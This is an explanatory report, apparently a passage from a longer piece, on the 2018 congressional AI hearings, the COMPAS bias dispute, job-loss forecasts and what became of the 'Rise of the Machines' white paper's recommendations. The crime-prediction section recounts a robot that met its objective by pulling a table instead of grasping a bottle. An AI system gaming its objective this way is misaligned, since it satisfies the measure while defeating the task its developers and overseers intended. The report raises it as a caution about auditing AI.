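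Clark suggested that decisions should be "sensible" even if nobody could fully audit them. He said disaster responders may be unable to explain what they did except by saying it seemed right, and the public accepts this because it trusts their training. But responders have passed exams and worked under supervision, and they share most of the common sense of the people they rescue. Issa disagreed with Clark. He played a recording of the computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and asked for algorithms that people can query and diagnose. He said judging a system by its outcomes alone was "not acceptable" and gave the example of the tax agency's computers, which had failed the day before, on the filing deadline, without anyone knowing why.

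### Predicting crime

Near the end of the hearing, Hurd asked whether governments should allow "pre-crime" systems, meaning algorithms that help decide whether to release a prisoner or that predict who will commit a crime.

Shapiro said it depended on the risk. He favored using biometrics and the analysis of people's voices and walks to find dangerous airline passengers. He was doubtful about using AI to decide prison releases, where officials have more time and where the country has a long history of treating people differently by race. A mistake can also do more harm there, since a prisoner may spend extra years in prison while an innocent passenger may only face an extra search.

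Clark answered with the story of OpenAI's robot, which had met its objective by pulling the table toward itself instead of picking up the water bottle. He said a crime prediction system might be making "completely bananas decisions" in the same way, and nobody would have an easy way to find out. The story also counts against his own remarks about trusting a system's training, since expert developers had trained the robot and could see what it was doing only because the table moved.

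Lyons wanted any discussion of such systems to include the communities they affect, and warned against moving a technology into settings that it may not suit. Buchanan said people sometimes call machine learning "money laundering for bias", because biased information goes in and comes out looking impartial. He was most worried about sentencing people with proprietary systems that the public cannot inspect. None of the four called for a ban. Buchanan pointed out that such systems were already in use, so Hurd's question was not hypothetical, and recommended the news organization ProPublica's reporting on one of them.

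### The COMPAS dispute

The system was COMPAS, a risk score sold by Northpointe. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that the score used answers to 137 questions, some answered by defendants and others taken from criminal records. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret but told the reporters that it included education and employment. Courts around the country were using scores like this at every stage from setting bond onward.

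ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. It found that about 60 percent of those rated as higher risk committed new crimes, and that this rate was the same for Black and white defendants. Only 20 percent of the people marked as likely to commit a violent crime did so, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

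The racial difference was in the score's mistakes. In ProPublica's table of results, reproduced in Downey's *Predicting Crime*, about 45 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants (the false positive rate). Among those who did reoffend, about 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had been rated as low risk (the false negative rate).

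In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. It argued that the score was fair because a higher-risk rating was equally predictive for both races.

Northpointe and ProPublica both had data to support their claims. Northpointe looked at the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend, while ProPublica looked at the share of people who did not reoffend but had been flagged. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot make both measures equal across the groups.

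To see why, suppose a score works equally well, by Northpointe's standard, for two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 60 percent of those flagged reoffend, and the score misses 35 percent of reoffenders. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share who reoffend, which is 50 percent in one and 40 percent in the other.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
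| Reoffenders flagged (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Everyone flagged | about 542 | about 433 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend | about 217 | about 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | about 43% | about 29% |

The general formula follows from the same steps. If *p* is the base rate, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend and *m* the share of reoffenders missed, then

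false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher *p* must have a higher false positive rate, unless the score produces no false positives or no true positives. A court could equalize the false positive rates by setting a different cutoff for each race, but the meaning of a "higher risk" label would then depend on the defendant's race.

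*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building ProPublica's dataset had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the error changes the share of flagged people who reoffend, the figure Northpointe relied on. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

I would not read the arithmetic as clearing COMPAS, though.

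ProPublica counted arrests, and if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, that group's measured base rate will be too high and the score will reflect that error. Choosing between the two standards is the kind of fairness judgment that Buchanan said has to come before any software test.

### Jobs

The witnesses and Kelly cited job-loss estimates that seem to contradict one another. Kelly and Buchanan both used a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, and Kelly also cited one by the McKinsey Global Institute. Shapiro preferred a lower figure from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Clark listed worldwide totals from the World Economic Forum, the research firm Gartner and McKinsey.

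| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 47% of US jobs | Jobs in occupations that machines could take over |
| McKinsey | Up to a third of US and German workers | People who may need a new occupation |
| OECD | 14% of jobs in member countries | Jobs that are "highly automatable" |
| World Economic Forum | 7 million lost, 2 million created | Worldwide changes by 2020 |
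| Gartner | 1.8 million lost, 2.3 million created | Worldwide changes by 2020 |
| McKinsey | 400–800 million lost, 555–890 million created | Worldwide changes by 2030 |

Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, while the OECD looked at the tasks that individual workers do. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day while another spends half the week advising clients, so software could replace the first much more easily than the second. This helps explain why the OECD put only 13 million American jobs at risk, less than a tenth of the total. It expected another 32 percent of jobs in its member countries to change. Neither study forecast how many people would be out of work, since an employer may find a machine too expensive even if it could do the job. McKinsey's estimate of a third includes people who lose one job and find another.

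Clark's totals count both job losses and gains, but they differ on whether the net effect is a loss or a gain. The World Economic Forum's figures imply a net loss of 5 million jobs, and Gartner's imply a net gain of half a million. McKinsey's ranges allow anything from a net loss of 245 million to a net gain of 490 million.

Clark told Kelly that both the gains and the losses would be uneven, and that government could not put retraining money where it would make a difference because nobody could predict the effect on a particular region. Economists had begun to study regional effects. A paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, cited in Buchanan's footnotes, compared American local labor markets and found that those more exposed to industrial robots had lost jobs and wages. But the average effect of past robots does not predict what will happen at the next factory, and it is of little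 use for predicting the effects of software that does office work.

Nobody can properly check the two forecasts for 2020, because the pandemic destroyed many times the number of jobs in either forecast that year, and no statistical agency counts the jobs eliminated by AI. Frey and Osborne gave only a loose timeframe of perhaps a decade or two. American employment was more than 20 million higher in 2025 than when they wrote, so mass job loss had not happened by then, though their claim was about what machines could do. McKinsey's forecast runs to 2030.

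Buchanan told Kelly that repetitive jobs would be lost first, even those that took some intellectual effort, while Shapiro expected the losses to be in unpleasant and unsafe jobs, such as making pizza dough in a cold, sterile room. When Kelly asked how to retrain people who lost their jobs, Shapiro suggested looking at what had worked before and mentioned customer service centers and basic programming. Both can involve much repetitive work, so by Buchanan's reasoning the retrained workers might soon be at risk again.

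## The "Rise of the Machines" white paper and what became of its recommendations

When Hurd opened the April hearing, he promised a summary of the series "in the coming weeks". The press release announcing it, the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), is dated September 25, five months later. The 15-page white paper names only Hurd and Kelly on its cover, although the text makes nonbinding recommendations on behalf of the whole subcommittee.

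Hurd and Kelly reported four findings:

- AI was an immature technology, and many of its abilities were still new.
- It was affecting the workforce, though nobody yet knew whether the effect was good, bad or neutral.
- It needed huge amounts of data, which could invade privacy or perpetuate bias even when people used the data for good purposes.
- It could disrupt every sector of society, in ways that people expected and in ways they did not.

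The second finding allows for every outcome, so it could hardly be wrong. The rest of the paper covers four challenges (workforce, privacy, bias and malicious use) and uses examples only from narrow AI.

### The recommendations and where they came from

The paper's ideas came from all three hearings. The earlier witnesses included Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and John Everett, a deputy director at DARPA.

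| Recommendation | Closest source |
|---|---|
| Raise federal research spending steadily | Intel and Nvidia in February, Kelly in March |
| Work with employers, unions and educators on retraining, and train the government's own staff in AI | Kelly, Shapiro and Clark in April |
| Have agencies review how privacy law already applies to AI, and update regulations where necessary | Etzioni in February and Shapiro in April |
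| Make sure the algorithms behind government decisions about people are "accountable and inspectable" | Isbell in February, and a letter from the Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Ask whether existing law covers a risk before changing or adding rules | Shapiro in April |
| Agree on a standard for measuring safety and security before any new regulation | Clark in April, in part |
| Pass the OPEN Government Data Act, which would make non-sensitive federal data freely available | Intel in February |
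| Hold a grand challenge, a public competition to solve a hard problem | Everett in March, Clark in April |

The footnotes cite the testimony of all four February witnesses but only two of the four April witnesses, Buchanan and Shapiro. Clark and Lyons do not appear by name, but "Rise of the Machines" quotes the malicious use report Clark helped write, recommends the AI Index he helped produce, and singles out NIST, the standards agency he had suggested.

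"Rise of the Machines" chiefly recommended a "steady increase" in research funding, but did not say how large. Hurd and Kelly cited U.S. research investment of $497 billion in 2015. That figure covers every field and includes companies as well as government, so it is a poor guide to federal spending on AI. More useful figures came from the House Oversight Committee's March hearing, where James Kurose of the National Science Foundation (NSF) testified that his agency had put $122 million into core AI research. It had left unfunded another $174 million in AI proposals rated competitive or highly competitive. Funding them all would have brought the total to $296 million, nearly two and a half times as much. Hurd responded "Wow" at the hearing, but the white paper leaves these figures out.

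Kelly gave up more than Hurd did, perhaps to produce a document that both parties could sign. In March she had attacked President Trump's 2019 budget, which she said would cut research outside the Defense Department by 21.2 percent, but the white paper lists that budget request among the signs that the administration recognized AI's importance. In April she had asked Congress to develop legislation for workers who might lose their jobs, but the paper instead encourages agencies to "engage more" with employers, unions and others. It does not even endorse the AI JOBS Act, a bill for a Labor Department study that two subcommittee members, Krishnamoorthi and the Republican Paul Mitchell, had introduced.

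The recommendation on bias kept more of its original force. The day after the April hearing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued in a letter to Hurd and Kelly that government decisions made with AI raise questions of accountability, due process and fairness. The word "inspectable" was Isbell's. According to the House Oversight Committee's February transcript, he wanted people to know what kind of data had gone into a system, such as whether a medical AI had learned to detect heart attacks mostly in men. He also wanted each algorithm to be able to explain its decisions. COMPAS would not have met that requirement, because its maker kept the calculation of its risk scores secret.

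Etzioni had warned the same hearing against making transparency a legal requirement. He asked members whether they would want their child diagnosed by a transparent system that is 80 percent accurate or a less transparent one that is 99 percent accurate. Hurd and Kelly did not mention this objection, but it is weaker against their recommendation, which covers only government decisions about people. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, while someone who loses a public benefit also needs to know the reason in order to appeal.

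The paper has a page of warnings about malicious use and almost no advice on it. Hurd and Kelly cited a survey in which 62 percent of security experts expected attackers to use AI within a year, and research showing that a few stickers on a stop sign could fool a self-driving car. They wrote that government must "consider" how people could use AI to do harm and "prepare for how to mitigate these harms". The House Oversight Committee's press release described this as "taking more active steps", a phrase that is not in the paper.

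### What they left out

"Rise of the Machines" omits five ideas from the April hearing: export controls, safe harbors, a revived Office of Technology Assessment, norms about what researchers should publish, and research on keeping AI systems aligned with their designers' aims. The paper calls for ways to measure whether AI products are safe, which is different from research on how to make them safe.

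The omission of export controls and safe harbors is easy to understand. Clark had told Issa that export controls would not work, and no other witness defended them. Buchanan would support safe harbors only for practices much better than those of 2018. The omission of safety research is harder to explain. Clark had written that government should help reduce the risks of AI, and had proposed competitions on the safety and predictability of AI systems. Buchanan wanted the United States to lead in safety research, and nobody at the hearing spoke against it.

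"Rise of the Machines" also omits immigration. Shapiro, Clark and Etzioni had all said that the country needed researchers from abroad, and Kelly had accused the administration of hostility to immigrants. The subject would have been hard to address in a joint paper in 2018.

Several ideas missing from "Rise of the Machines" later reappeared in other forms. Congress never revived the Office of Technology Assessment, but in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a larger team to assess new technologies. In February 2019, OpenAI tried out a publication norm by withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Texas adopted something like Issa's safe harbor in 2025, in an AI law that gives a company a defense if it finds a violation through its own review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on AI risk. Export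 controls returned in 2022 as restrictions on chips.

### Should standards come before regulation?

Hurd and Kelly wanted no new regulations until there was at least "a widely agreed upon standard" for judging how safe and secure AI products are. Most of their other recommendations were for money, study or consultation, but this one set a condition on future law that no witness had asked for. Clark came closest when he wrote that regulation would be easier once researchers had settled on norms. But he had also told Connolly that government should write rules before harm occurred.

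There is a good case for the condition. Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2018 requiring self-driving cars to be safe. A regulator would have had to decide whether to count crashes per mile, injuries per mile or the number of times a human driver had to take over. A company could have done well on any of these by testing on empty roads in good weather. Without an agreed test, two companies with very different cars could both have claimed to comply, and neither could have predicted how a court would rule. Agreeing on a test for AI as a whole would be even harder. Etzioni asked in February where software stops and AI begins, and argued that Congress should regulate particular applications because the field was too amorphous.

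Buchanan's warning that safe harbors could lock in weak practices also supports taking time over standards.

The condition, however, postpones regulation until a standard exists. Hurd and Kelly set no deadline and did not say who would decide when agreement was wide enough. The companies that a rule would cover usually help write technical standards, so a company that prefers no rule has a reason to keep disagreeing.

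Clark complained of secrecy about self-driving cars, and the obvious remedy is a law requiring developers to report their performance figures. But if that law has to wait for an agreed way of measuring safety, and nobody can work out the measure without the figures, there will be neither a law nor a measure.

Many useful rules don't require a measure of safety. Three days after the white paper came out, California's governor signed a law requiring automated accounts to be identified as such when they are used to sell something or influence a vote. Etzioni had proposed such labels in February. Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel disagreed, comparing them to California's cancer warnings, which he said were on so many products that they had become uninformative. His objection is reasonable, but a standard for measuring safety would not settle it. Hurd and Kelly recommended that government algorithms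 be inspectable, and did not make this conditional on such a standard.

"Rise of the Machines" uses the history of the internet to support its cautious approach, as Shapiro had done. According to the paper, government took a "hands-off approach" in the 1990s and mostly let private companies lead. Yet the paper's list of privacy laws that might apply to AI includes the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1998. The paper also doesn't mention Facebook or Cambridge Analytica, although Kelly had raised both in April as examples of what could go wrong online.

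The condition makes the most sense for rules that require a certain level of safety. It is a poor reason to delay rules on disclosure, record-keeping or accident reporting, because those rules could supply the evidence for a standard.

### Open data and research money

Congress acted first on open data. President Trump signed the OPEN Government Data Act on January 14, 2019, as part of a larger law on using evidence in policymaking. Hurd and Kelly can take little credit for the idea, since the House had passed the bill in 2017, before their first hearing. They had also asked the administration to carry out the law "as quickly as possible", but the White House budget office did not issue its main guidance on opening up the data until January 2025, six years after the law passed.

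The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 matches more of the white paper. It became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress passed over Trump's veto. The act authorized a little over $6 billion for AI research over five years, ordered a study of AI's effects on the workforce and told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The overlap is better evidence of agreement than of influence, because the leaders of the House Science Committee had sponsored the original bill and many of its ideas were older than the white paper. The Obama administration had published a national plan for AI research in 2016, and Hurd and Kelly urged the Trump administration to build on that plan.

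An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. The NSF's total budget was about $7.8 billion in 2018. It had passed $9 billion by 2023 and then fell. For 2026 the Trump administration asked for $3.9 billion, a cut of more than half, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. The 2026 budget is about 13 percent higher than in 2018, but consumer prices rose by roughly 30 percent, so the agency can fund less research than it could when Hurd and Kelly asked for a steady increase. AI has done better than other subjects. By 2024 the NSF put its spending on AI at more than $700 million a year, though that figure covers more kinds of work than Kurose's $122 million.

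The white paper did not specify a problem, an agency or a prize for its grand challenge. In 2019 the agency that runs Medicare started a contest that came close to what Hurd had described to Clark the year before. Teams used Medicare records to predict which patients would have unplanned hospital stays, and the winner received $1 million in 2021. DARPA later ran a two-year contest, ending in 2025, for AI systems that find and fix software flaws. Agencies had held such contests long before the white paper, so neither is good evidence that anyone followed its advice.

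### NIST's framework and the government's own AI

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework sorts risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and describes what an organization should do under each. It sets no test that a product can pass or fail, so it is not the standard Hurd and Kelly had in mind. NIST listed the lack of agreed ways to measure AI risk among the problems still to be solved. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

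The government restricted Anthropic's new models in June 2026 without the standard in place. An agreed measure would have helped in the dispute that followed, which supports the white paper's emphasis on standards but not the idea that every rule should wait for them.

Federal agencies now have fairly detailed rules for their own use of AI. In December 2020 Trump ordered most of them to publish lists of the AI systems they used. The Biden administration added requirements in March 2024 for systems that affect people's rights or safety. Trump's budget office replaced those requirements in April 2025 but kept much of their substance. Before using AI as a main basis for important decisions about people, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must also monitor the system, ensure human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply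 or stop using such systems, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

These rules do a good deal to make federal algorithms accountable, but less to make them inspectable in Isbell's sense, because an agency can comply while using a system that cannot explain its output. They also cover only federal agencies, while Hurd and Kelly had addressed state and local ones too, so the rules do not apply to a state court that uses a score like COMPAS.

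The recommendation to look at existing law first also formally became federal policy. In November 2020 the White House budget office told agencies to consider whether they needed new rules for AI and to publish a plan reporting what legal powers they already had over it. At the end of 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University found that most of the agencies they examined had not published the plan. An agency needs to know which of its powers apply to AI before it can judge whether existing law is enough.

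### The 2020 resolution and the fight over state laws

The measure most clearly linked to the white paper is one that Hurd and Kelly wrote themselves. In September 2020, after working with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, they introduced a House resolution on the principles that should guide a national AI strategy. It covered the workforce, national security, research and ethics. The House adopted it that December, a month before Hurd left Congress. Like the "sense of Congress" that Shapiro had suggested, the resolution had no legal force.

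His subcommittee no longer existed by then. After Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, the Oversight Committee assigned its subjects to another subcommittee. A successor, the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, held the hearing published as the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) on September 17, 2025. Its subtitle, "The Future of Artificial Intelligence", is at least as broad as that of the April 2018 hearing, "Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy".

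At the 2018 hearing, the witnesses and members discussed what the federal government should do and hardly mentioned the states. By the 2025 hearing, many states had passed their own AI laws, and Congress was arguing about whether to stop them. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that provision.

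Supporters of the ban said that companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules. Etzioni had argued something narrower in February 2018, that a patchwork of state and city rules for self-driving cars would be confusing. But he wanted federal regulation instead, and the House bill would have blocked state laws without putting federal rules in their place. The white paper does not call for blocking state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them.
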